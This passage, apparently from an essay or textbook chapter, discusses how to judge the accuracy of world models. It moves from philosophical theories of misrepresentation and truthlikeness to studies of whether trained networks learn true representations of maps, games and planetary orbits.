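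The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory on this contrast. He held that a state *indicates* a fact only if the fact obtains and the state guarantees it under the background conditions, so nothing can indicate falsely. A state *represents* what it has the function of indicating, and something can fail at its function and still have it. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" still has the function of indicating the fuel level, so it misrepresents an empty tank. On this view, a program's mistakes don't show that it lacks a model, because anything that represents the board can also misrepresent it.

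However, we can't call a state mistaken without knowing what it represents, and that is hard to determine. Suppose a state in a person's brain occurs when they see a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night. On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so this one represents "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person was right about the cow. Every apparent error would then count as a correct representation of a longer list of things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, after the logician's word for an "or" statement.

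Fodor objected to the proposal that only causes in normal conditions, such as a good view in daylight, determine what a state means. On that proposal, he argued, the state could mean "horse seen in daylight" rather than "horse". Even if it means "horse" in daylight, we would still need a reason why it should mean the same in the dark.

Dretske's reply appeals to function. Evolution or learning kept the state because it indicated horses, not because cows sometimes triggered it on dark nights. Ruth Millikan, whose theory also appeals to function, looks at how the rest of the system uses the state. *Teleosemantics* explains her approach with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one call, look up at a second and look down at a third. The first call means "leopard" because climbing a tree is the right response to a leopard. If a monkey gives that call when there is only an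 antelope, the call is false because the others climb needlessly. Similarly, if a person responds to the horse state by fetching a saddle, that is a reason to think the state means "horse".

These replies don't always give a single answer. A frog snaps at small dark things that move, most of which are flies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, evolution can be said to have selected the frog's visual system for detecting flies, or for detecting black dots, which happened to be flies. If the frog snaps at a pellet, its visual system is wrong on the first reading but not on the second. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that theories based on a system's history have persistent difficulty giving states definite contents while also leaving room for error. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and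 Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, adds that such theories have trouble with states that are wrong in the same way every time. For example, if objects turned out to have no colours, our experience of colour would always be wrong.

The same difficulty arises for trained networks. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives a loan applicant a score of 550, and ask what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Its programmers trained it to match human assessors' scores in millions of old cases, so its function could be to represent either creditworthiness or what an assessor would have said. If the assessors were unfair to people like her, the score may misrepresent her creditworthiness but correctly represent what an assessor would have said.

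Suppose a chess network has an internal state that is usually active when there is a pawn on e4, and training preserved that state because it helped to predict moves. The state might represent the pawn, or it might represent "a game of the type that usually has a pawn on e4". If it is still active in a strange game where the pawn is gone, a wrong prediction could come from a mistaken record of the board or from a *shortcut*, a rule that gives right answers in common cases without tracking what makes them right. Following Millikan, we can look at how the state is used elsewhere in the network. If the rest of the network treats e4 as blocked for rooks, open to capture and a source of attacks on neighbouring squares, it becomes much more plausible that the state represents the pawn. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, described earlier, leaves less to interpretation because the researcher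 chooses the description that the internal activity has to match, and therefore what counts as an error.

### How one false model can be closer to the truth than another

Once we know what a model represents, we can ask how far off it is. The solar system has eight planets. Someone who thinks it has nine is wrong, but much less wrong than someone who thinks it has nine billion. Philosophers call this closeness to the truth *truthlikeness*, or verisimilitude, and it has proved hard to define.

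Karl Popper made the first serious attempt in the early 1960s. He treated a theory as the set of all its logical consequences, some true and some false. Let $A_T$ be the true consequences of theory $A$ and $A_F$ the false ones. On his definition, $A$ is closer to the truth than $B$ if

$$B_T \subseteq A_T \quad\text{and}\quad A_F \subseteq B_F,$$

and the two theories differ in at least one of these respects. In other words, $A$ has all of $B$'s truths and no falsehoods that $B$ lacks, and it improves on $B$ somewhere.

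In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can meet this condition. Suppose $A$ is false and $f$ is one of its false consequences.

- Say $A$ implies some truth $t$ that $B$ doesn't. Then $A$ also implies "$f$ and $t$", which is false. $B$ can't imply it without implying $t$, so $A$ has a falsehood that $B$ lacks.
- Say $B$ implies some falsehood $g$ that $A$ doesn't. Then $B$ also implies "not $f$, or $g$", which is true because $f$ is false. $A$ can't imply it, because $A$ implies $f$ and the two together would give $g$. So $B$ has a truth that $A$ lacks.

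A false theory can't gain true consequences without also gaining false ones, or lose false consequences without also losing true ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) discusses the problem using a toy world in which the weather is either hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. Suppose it is actually hot, rainy and windy. The forecast "hot, rainy and still" makes one mistake, and "cold, dry and still" makes three. The better forecast implies the truth that it is hot, but it also implies the falsehood "hot and still", which the worse one doesn't. The worse forecast implies the falsehood that it is cold, but it also implies the truth "windy or cold", which the better one doesn't. Counting consequences doesn't help, since each forecast has 64 true and 64 false ones (treating logically equivalent statements as the same).

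Popper considered comparing theories only by their true consequences. By that measure, adding any claim to a false theory could never move it further from the truth. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

Tichý proposed measuring similarity directly. The distance between two kinds of weather is the number of features on which they differ. A forecast that leaves something open gets the average distance of the possibilities it allows, so "hot and rainy" scores 0.5, the average of 0 for the windy possibility and 1 for the still one. Graham Oddie later developed this approach. Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed a measure that also penalises vagueness. Its simplest version averages the distance of the nearest possibility that a forecast allows and the total distance of all the possibilities it allows.

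| Forecast | True? | Tichý and Oddie's distance | Niiniluoto's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy and still | No | 1 | 1 |
| Either hot or cold | Yes | 1.5 | 6 |
| Cold, dry and windy | No | 2 | 2 |
| Cold and dry | No | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | No | 3 | 3 |

Both measures rank the forecast with one mistake above the forecast with three, which Popper's definition couldn't do. Both also rank "hot, rainy and still" above the true but useless "either hot or cold". They differ on whether adding "still" makes "cold and dry" worse, and on whether a forecast that is wrong about everything is worse than one that gives no information. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner object that there are many ways to extend the distance to vague statements and no objective way to choose among them.

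### The ranking depends on the description

Miller had a more basic objection. We can call the weather *minnesotan* if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *arizonan* if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. We can then describe every kind of weather by whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan, and the actual weather is all three.

| Forecast | Mistakes | The same forecast in the new terms | Mistakes |
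|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The ranking has reversed, although the facts and forecasts are the same. Logic doesn't favour either vocabulary. The new words may seem artificial because we defined them from the old ones, but someone who grew up with the new words could do the reverse and define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan".

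Some philosophers reply that certain properties are more fundamental than others, and that science can discover which. Rain has its own causes and effects, but being minnesotan apparently doesn't. Tichý argued instead that the two vocabularies describe different possibilities, because a possibility is partly defined by which others it is close to. A drawback of his reply is that two groups of forecasters could respond to the same evidence and end up at very different distances from the truth, with no common standard for comparing them.

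The reply about fundamental properties seems right for the weather, but it doesn't help when both descriptions are natural. Suppose a chess position has ten pieces. We can list the square of each piece, or we can give the white king's square and the positions of the other nine pieces relative to it. We can work out either list from the other. One program records every piece one square too far to the right, while another's only error is placing the white king one square off.

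| Error in the record | Correct items, listing squares | Correct items, relative to the king |
|---|---|---|
| Every piece is one square too far right | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Only the white king is out of place | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Both records are 90% accurate by one count and 0% accurate by another. A single accuracy score for a model therefore has no definite meaning unless we specify which facts it counts and how much each one matters, just as an error rate has no definite meaning without a specified set of cases.

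Log loss avoids Miller's objection because it depends only on the probability the predictor gave to the weather that occurred, and renaming the eight kinds of weather doesn't change that probability. But it also doesn't measure how similar a forecast was to the actual weather. If both are wrong, a forecaster who is certain of "cold, rainy and windy" gets the same infinite penalty as one who is certain of "cold, dry and still", so we can't use log loss to decide which was closer.

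We could also compare models by how well they answer the questions someone wants to ask. The record in which everything has shifted is better for finding out whether the white king is in check, because check depends only on where the pieces stand relative to one another. The other record is better for finding out which squares are empty.

### Accuracy within a domain

Popper wanted a definition of truthlikeness partly so that he could say that Einstein's theory of gravity is probably not true, but is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's (quoted in Johansson 2016, *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*). Newton's theory is a good test of what "accurate but wrong" can mean, because astronomers had to deal with two of its apparent errors.

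By the 1840s, Uranus had deviated from the path Newton's law predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier separately calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's predicted position.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, mostly because other planets pull on Mercury. After subtracting their effects, later astronomers were left with about 43 arcseconds per century, where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. At that rate, the unexplained part would take three million years to complete one turn. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody ever found it. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory, general relativity, predicts an extra shift per orbit of

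$$\frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1-e^2)} \approx 5.0 \times 10^{-7} \text{ radians} \approx 0.10 \text{ arcseconds},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the Sun's mass, $c$ is the speed of light, and $a$ and $e$ describe the size and elongation of Mercury's orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

Predicting an orbit requires a list of the bodies involved and a law for how they move. Newton's law was accurate enough for Uranus, but the list was missing a planet. Mercury's orbit differed from predictions because the law was wrong, even though the list was adequate. Le Verrier explained both anomalies by proposing an unseen planet, and he was right only about Uranus. The failed predictions didn't show which part of the model was wrong, and the small size of Mercury's anomaly didn't mean that a small repair would be enough.

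General relativity also shows that Newton's theory is accurate where gravity is weak and speeds are far below that of light. The same formula gives an extra shift of only about four arcseconds per century for the Earth. This account specifies where the errors should be small, so observations could contradict it.

Accurate predictions in a domain don't make the rest of the picture accurate, however. Newton's theory has a force that acts instantly across empty space, while general relativity has curved space and time. They give nearly the same orbits for most planets. (Networks trained on planetary orbits, discussed later, can predict well without even Newton's law.)

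### Deliberate falsehoods

Scientists also use models that they know to be false. The ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT,$$

relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of $n$ moles of gas, with $R$ a constant. One can derive it by assuming that molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. Both assumptions are false of every real gas. The van der Waals equation makes a rough correction for each:

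$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT,$$

where $a$ depends on how strongly the molecules attract each other and $b$ on their size.

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin (27°C) in a 25-litre container, the ideal law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar and the corrected equation gives 0.994, so the false assumptions hardly matter. If we squeeze the same gas into a quarter of a litre, the ideal law gives 100 bar and the corrected equation gives 62, because the molecules are now close enough together for their size and attraction to matter. A false assumption of this kind is an *idealisation*. It differs from an ordinary mistake because the people who use it know that it is false, and often know when it will make their predictions inaccurate.

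The statistician George Box wrote that all models are wrong, and he used the ideal gas law as an example of a wrong model that is useful. In the 1976 paper where he made the remark, he also told scientists to watch for what is *importantly* wrong, so the remark does not excuse every error, though people sometimes quote it that way. Ignoring the size of molecules is importantly wrong for the gas in the small container.

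### Accuracy for a purpose

*Reinforcement learning*, which trains a system through rewards, has a precise version of the idea that only some errors matter. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model used for planning only has to be right about what affects the value of plans.

Suppose that when the robot vacuum cleaner from earlier drives forward from the hallway, it reaches the left-hand tile with probability 0.9 and the right-hand tile with probability 0.1. Its model has these probabilities swapped. By Richens and colleagues' measure, the model's error is 0.8, which is very large. But if both tiles are equally dirty and reaching either is worth 10 points, the true value of driving forward is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 10 = 10$, and the model's estimate is $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. The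 error doesn't affect any decision about whether to drive forward.

For the general definition, let a *policy* $\pi$ be a rule for choosing actions, and let $v$ be a function that assigns a value to each state. The *Bellman operator* $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ updates the value of a state $s$ by looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. A model has its own version of the operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, which uses the model's rewards and probabilities in place of the true ones. The model is *value equivalent* to the real environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

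$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad\text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

The two sets represent the model's purpose. With a small purpose, many false models qualify. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of qualifying models. If the rewards are known, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a set of possible transition tables with dimension at most

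$$|\mathcal{S}|\left(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. In a world with three states and two actions, two policies and two functions leave at most six dimensions of freedom. A third function leaves none, so the only qualifying model is the true one. Accuracy for every purpose is therefore just accuracy.

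Restricting a model's purpose helps when the model is too small to be right about everything. The usual method picks the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability, which minimises log loss. Grimm and colleagues prove that this method can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. In simple tasks such as moving through four rooms and catching a falling object, they also found that agents did better when they planned with value-equivalent models than with models chosen by the usual method, especially when the models had to be very small. So the model with the lowest log loss isn't necessarily the best one to plan with.

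Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, apply this lesson to models that predict video for robots. They argue that a single score for all uses is hard to defend. A model can produce realistic video of what usually happens next but be wrong about what would happen if the robot did something unusual, and a robot needs the second kind of prediction to choose between actions. They want researchers to declare the intended use and test for it. Declaring it in advance matters because nearly any model is accurate for some purpose, as a clock stopped at twelve is for someone who only checks the time at noon.

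### When the purpose changes

One objection is that purposes change. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's owner makes the right-hand tile worth nothing because a cat is asleep on it. Driving forward is now worth 9 points, but the model's estimate is 1. The model was always wrong about where the vacuum cleaner would go, and the error didn't show in the old task.

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, shows how this can happen in a trained network. Four hidden quantities determined everything that mattered in the task, and the network could have extracted them fairly well from its input images. But the images also contained a more prominent distraction. When the training target was a single value, a *probe* (a small classifier or similar tool trained to infer the state of the world from a network's internal activity) recovered 10% of the variation in the four quantities.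 When the target covered all four, it recovered 76.5%. The number of quantities the network retained rose with the number of independent targets, from one to four. This fits Grimm and colleagues' theorem that each new demand removes some freedom to be wrong. The effect depends on what else the network learns from, though. When the quantities were easy to learn by reconstructing the images, a single-value target was enough.

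Even a new plan for the same task can expose a model's errors. The game-playing system MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and good moves without having to predict the next board or screen. The original paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), says such methods aim for an abstract model in which planning is equivalent to planning in the real environment. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how close MuZero comes to this aim by training 80 agents on three games (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and Atari's Breakout). The agents' models predicted rewards very accurately over a few steps of the agents' usual play. The errors grew over longer sequences and for sequences of actions the agent was unlikely to choose.

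A learned preference for certain moves normally guides MuZero's search. To make planning rely on the model, He and colleagues removed this preference and the learned estimates of how good each position is. MuZero then failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout. Their explanation is that the learned preference normally keeps the search among actions that the model predicts well. These results are evidence against MuZero's training method more than against value equivalence, since the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the agents' own play.

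An alternative is to learn how the world changes separately from any goal. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes this as the main advantage of world models, because an agent can reuse the same model when its rewards change. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) warns that training on reward alone can produce shortcuts that work only for the training task. It proposes training part of the model to match named properties of the world, so that people can use those properties to specify new rewards. But this works only if someone has already named the properties that the new task depends on. A general-purpose model also uses capacity on details that may never matter, which Grimm and colleagues wanted to avoid.

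A network that learns chess from game records also has a narrow purpose, predicting the next move. If people nearly always make the same move in two different positions, the network can treat the positions as identical and lose very little accuracy. Listing every legal move in each position is a different purpose, and the same model may give badly wrong answers when used for it.

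## Can a predictor be right almost always and still have a badly wrong model?

It can, and a simple game shows how. Picture an upright board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Two players take turns to drop a disc into a column, and they continue until the board is full. The only rule is that nobody may choose a full column. Now take a predictor that gives each column a probability of 1/7 at every turn, whatever has happened so far. It has no information about the board. But if we pick the number of discs in each column at random, from 0 to 1,000, the chance that no column is full is

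$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 99.3\%.$$

In those states every column is legal, so the predictor's set of possible moves is exactly right. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this game to warn about a common test of networks, which counts how often the predicted next move is legal.

### Exact prediction and nearly exact prediction

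Their paper deals with worlds that work like a *finite automaton*. An automaton has a finite list of states, a finite list of symbols, and a table that, for each pair of state and symbol, either gives the next state or marks the symbol as not allowed. In the disc game, the state is the number of discs in each column and the symbols are the column numbers. On a street map, the state is the intersection where a car is, the symbols are compass directions, and a direction is not allowed if no street leaves that way.

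Write $L^W(q)$ for the set of continuations that the automaton $W$ allows from state $q$. Write $L^m(s)$ for the set of continuations that the predictor $m$ can produce after the sequence $s$, meaning that it gives each symbol a positive probability when that symbol's turn comes. The predictor *recovers* the automaton if

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q) \quad\text{for every state } q \text{ and every sequence } s \text{ that leads to it.}$$

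Vafa and colleagues prove that a predictor can produce exactly the legal continuations of every legal sequence, whatever their length, if and only if it gives a positive probability to exactly the legal next symbols after every legal sequence. A continuation is legal if each of its symbols is legal in turn, and the predictor can produce it if each symbol has a positive probability in turn. If the two conditions agree at every step, they agree about the whole continuation. The converse holds because a single symbol is a continuation of length one.

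A predictor that is exactly right about the next step after every possible history has therefore recovered the rules. The disc game shows that this theorem doesn't extend to predictors that are only nearly right after nearly every history, since a predictor can be exactly right in 99.3% of the game's states while containing no information about any of them.

This can happen because different states often allow the same next moves. Suppose column 1 holds 999 discs on one board and 990 on another, and the other columns are empty. All seven columns are open on both boards, so any single move is legal on both. Dropping two discs in column 1 is legal only on the second board, because the first has room for just one more. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, guarantees that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence of moves is legal from one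 but not the other, though that sequence may be long.

### Two stricter tests

Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two tests that look further ahead. The *compression test* checks whether a predictor treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state:

1. Pick a state and two different sequences that lead to it.
2. Let the predictor continue the first sequence 30 times, using only symbols to which it gives a probability above 1%.
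3. Check whether it also gives every symbol in those continuations a probability above 1% after the second sequence.
4. Pass the pair only if all 30 continuations pass.

The *distinction test* checks whether it treats different states differently:

1. Pick two different states and a sequence that leads to each.
2. List the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second.
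3. Find the share of these that the predictor accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second. This share is the test's *recall*.

The test also has a *precision* score. It takes the continuations that the predictor accepts after the first sequence but not the second, and measures what share of them actually separate the two states.

A predictor needs to pass both the compression and distinction tests. The predictor that ignores the board gets a perfect compression score because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is zero. A predictor that treated every history as a new situation could do well on distinction but poorly on compression.

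### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns as compass directions. Vafa and colleagues made three training sets. The first contained the shortest routes for 2.9 million real taxi trips. For the second, they added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic, then found the shortest routes, which gave 31 million examples. The third contained 91 million random walks, which take a random legal turn at each intersection.

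On new trips, each of the three networks' top choice was a legal turn almost 100% of the time. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid, and the shortest-route network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Results on the stricter tests were very different.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
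|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

In the detour columns, the researchers replaced each of the network's turns with a random legal turn at the stated probability. The shortest routes average about 39 turns, so with a 1% chance per turn, about a third of them contain a replacement. At that rate, about a third of the shortest-route network's routes failed, which suggests that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to make a route fail.

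In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained new networks on the shortest routes and found the same gap. Their ordinary network produced valid routes 99.3% of the time without detours and 69.2% with 1% detours, and its compression score was 0.11. Training a network to predict up to eight turns ahead, with extra terms to keep its internal states consistent, raised these figures only to 99.8%, 73.3% and 0.14.

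### How much do the scores depend on the test?

A threshold is needed because a real network gives every symbol at least a tiny probability, so under the strict definition it could never recover a map with any illegal turns. The 1% value is a choice, and Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with other thresholds on smaller samples.

| Threshold | Shortest routes: compression | Shortest routes: recall | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall |
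|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Neither network gets a perfect result on both tests at any threshold, so we can safely say that neither recovered the map exactly. How far the random-walk network fell short is much less certain, because at a threshold of 0.01% it looks fairly close.

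The compression test is also strict. If 30 continuations have 40 turns each, a pair has to pass 1,200 checks. A network that independently failed one check in 1,700 would fail about half of the pairs, so a network can score 0.50 even if it rarely fails at any single step.

The two networks trained on efficient routes scored low partly because the distinction test covers every legal turn, while their training data covered only the turns on efficient routes. Drivers on a shortest route don't turn away from their destination, so a perfect predictor of such routes would give those turns a probability of zero and fail the test, however accurate its map of the streets. In the traffic data, the turns so far also carry information about which streets are slow, so a perfect predictor might correctly continue two routes to the same intersection in different ways. The networks' failures on detours are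 harder to explain this way. A driver with an accurate map can still reach the destination after a wrong turn, and these networks often couldn't.

### A control with the same error rate

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. They collected routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and used an algorithm to process them turn by turn. If a turn matched a real street, the algorithm added that street to the map. Otherwise, it invented a street in that direction, ending at the nearby intersection from which the most later turns were possible. The random-walk network's map had streets that were labelled northwest but ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others.

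The researchers tested whether any set of routes with a few mistakes would produce a map like this. They took valid routes and altered a turn in 20% of them, because 20% of the random-walk network's routes were invalid. The same algorithm then produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan. The two sets of routes had the same error rate but implied very different maps, because the error rate measures only how many routes are invalid, not how they go wrong.

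This control rules out one explanation of the network's errors, that it had the right model but occasionally output the wrong turn. After such an error, the car is still where it should be, so the rest of the route fits the real streets. But a network with a perfect map can also lose track of where the car is. Every later turn then fits the wrong location, and the algorithm adds a strange street to account for the route.

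### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the random-walk network and found that it was in this second situation. They first looked for a pattern of activity that stood for each intersection. For 99.6% of the intersections, these patterns identified the car's location correctly at least 90% of the time. Then, in the middle of a route, they replaced the pattern for the current intersection with the pattern for another one near the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. When they inserted the pattern for a random intersection instead, it did so in 8%.

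The network also represented the streets. When the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection and then gave the network a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of the streets they tested, and was among the five that grew most for 93%.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to overlap between the patterns, thousands of which share a small part of the network's internal space. Late in a long route that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can outweigh it. These conditions occur at about 0.1% of positions in ordinary training routes but 5.4% in the map-drawing test. Strengthening the correct signal after every turn raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. In all 146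 pairs of routes the researchers inspected from the compression test, including the 94 that failed, the network placed both routes at the right intersection.

So Vafa and colleagues went too far when they inferred from this network's strange routes that its map was incoherent. The network had an accurate model of how states change but sometimes lost track of the current state, a distinction explained in the first section. Their control still shows that the errors weren't isolated mistakes, and it may understate the difference. Beckmann and colleagues found an illegal turn in 8.5% of the network's routes, while 19% failed to reach the destination. If most of the 20% of routes counted as invalid were ones that never reached the destination, the control contained more illegal turns than the network's own routes and still gave a better map.

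By the same measures, the two networks trained on efficient routes reliably identified only 13% and 17% of intersections. Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct next intersection from their activity for 24% and 12% of possible turns, compared with 89% for the random-walk network. (The original study's probe had found the right intersection in over 90% of cases for both networks, but it averaged over ordinary trips, in which busy intersections count many times.) All three networks named a legal turn almost 100% of the time on ordinary trips, although only the random-walk network had an accurate map.

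The training data made the biggest difference, and the design of the networks may also matter. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) note that a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, can look back at every earlier symbol, so it doesn't have to keep a compact summary of the current state. They train a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next symbol. They prove that if it does both perfectly, its internal state must contain everything in the past that matters for the future. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks trained on random walks, this method raised the share of turns with a readable next intersection from 82% to 95%, but raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.56.

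### Othello and logic puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between two existing networks for Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over their opponent's discs. One network had learned from championship games and the other from random legal games. Both did well on the usual tests of legal moves, and both produced perfect games when left alone. But the championship network had a compression score of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, while the random-game network scored 0.98 and 1.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with other legal ones, the championship network completed 5% of its games without an illegal move and the random-game network 97%. (How such networks represent the board internally is the subject of a later section.)

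Random games show worse play than championship games, but they contain many more kinds of position. A network trained on championship games can rely on strong players avoiding most legal moves. It can't do that with random games or random walks, where the only thing to learn is which moves are legal.

The same paper tested eight language models from 2023 and 2024 on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. A typical clue was that one person sat two seats from another. When the clues fixed the whole arrangement, the models solved 77% to 100% of the puzzles. The compression test gave a model two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether a further statement was possible. GPT-4 solved every complete puzzle but passed this test for only 21% of the states. The test used up to five statements per state, so if the failures were independent, GPT-4 would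 have had to give contradictory answers on about 27% of statements, which is too many to blame on a strict scoring rule. These results are dated, since later models are far more capable.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about physics, where predictions can be more or less accurate, unlike turns and board moves, which are either legal or illegal. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

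They then *fine-tuned* the network, which means that they trained it a little further on a new task. The task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described them, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the force doesn't depend on distance at all. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that estimates the force from the most similar known cases. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

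These formulas describe the bad guesses that the network made after fine-tuning. They don't show that it had been predicting orbits with a false law of gravity, and it may have used no law of force at all. The experiment does show that the network's accurate predictions didn't depend on masses and distances in a form that it could easily reuse.

### What a network falls back on

The force experiment tests a single quantity. Vafa and colleagues also propose a general method, the *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data leave several open. If a network has learned the states of some world, it should fall back on those states when it learns something new from a few examples. For a game, the method works like this:

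1. Give each board position a random label, 0 or 1. Different move sequences that lead to the same position get the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples.
3. Record its predictions for other move sequences.
4. Repeat with new labels, 100 times in all.

Two scores summarise the results:

$$\text{respecting state} = P(\text{same prediction} \mid \text{same state}),$$

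$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - P(\text{same prediction} \mid \text{different states}).$$

The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games produced legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 and 0.62. An identical network with no Othello training scored higher on both measures, at 0.71 and 0.84, so these scores show no benefit from the training.

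Other results in the paper show that the trained network did have useful information about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned both networks to say which colour had more discs, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. The researchers attribute the trained network's low scores to its grouping positions by their legal moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. They also fine-tuned a network of another type to draw the whole board. It often drew boards with discs in the wrong places but exactly the right set of legal moves.

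Such grouping doesn't prove that a network lacks an accurate model. Beckmann and colleagues also found it in the random-walk taxi network, where intersections with the same exits had similar patterns. The grouping made the network more reliable, because when it confuses two intersections, a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

### Why the first network missed Newton's law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits to choices in the network's design and training. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol. At the start of training, it represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones, so it had to learn from examples which positions were close together, and it only partly succeeded. After training, the best simple readout of a coordinate from the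 network's symbols accounted for 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. The force depends on distance, which is hard to compute when positions are represented this way.

The obvious remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the network's small errors, which fed into its next predictions and grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

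Newton's law still didn't appear. When the network could see the last 100 positions, a probe of its activity could explain 99.8% of the variation in the shape and direction of the planet's ellipse, but only about 90% of the variation in the force. This is closer to Johannes Kepler's account, which describes the shape of planets' orbits, than to Newton's, which explains them by a force.

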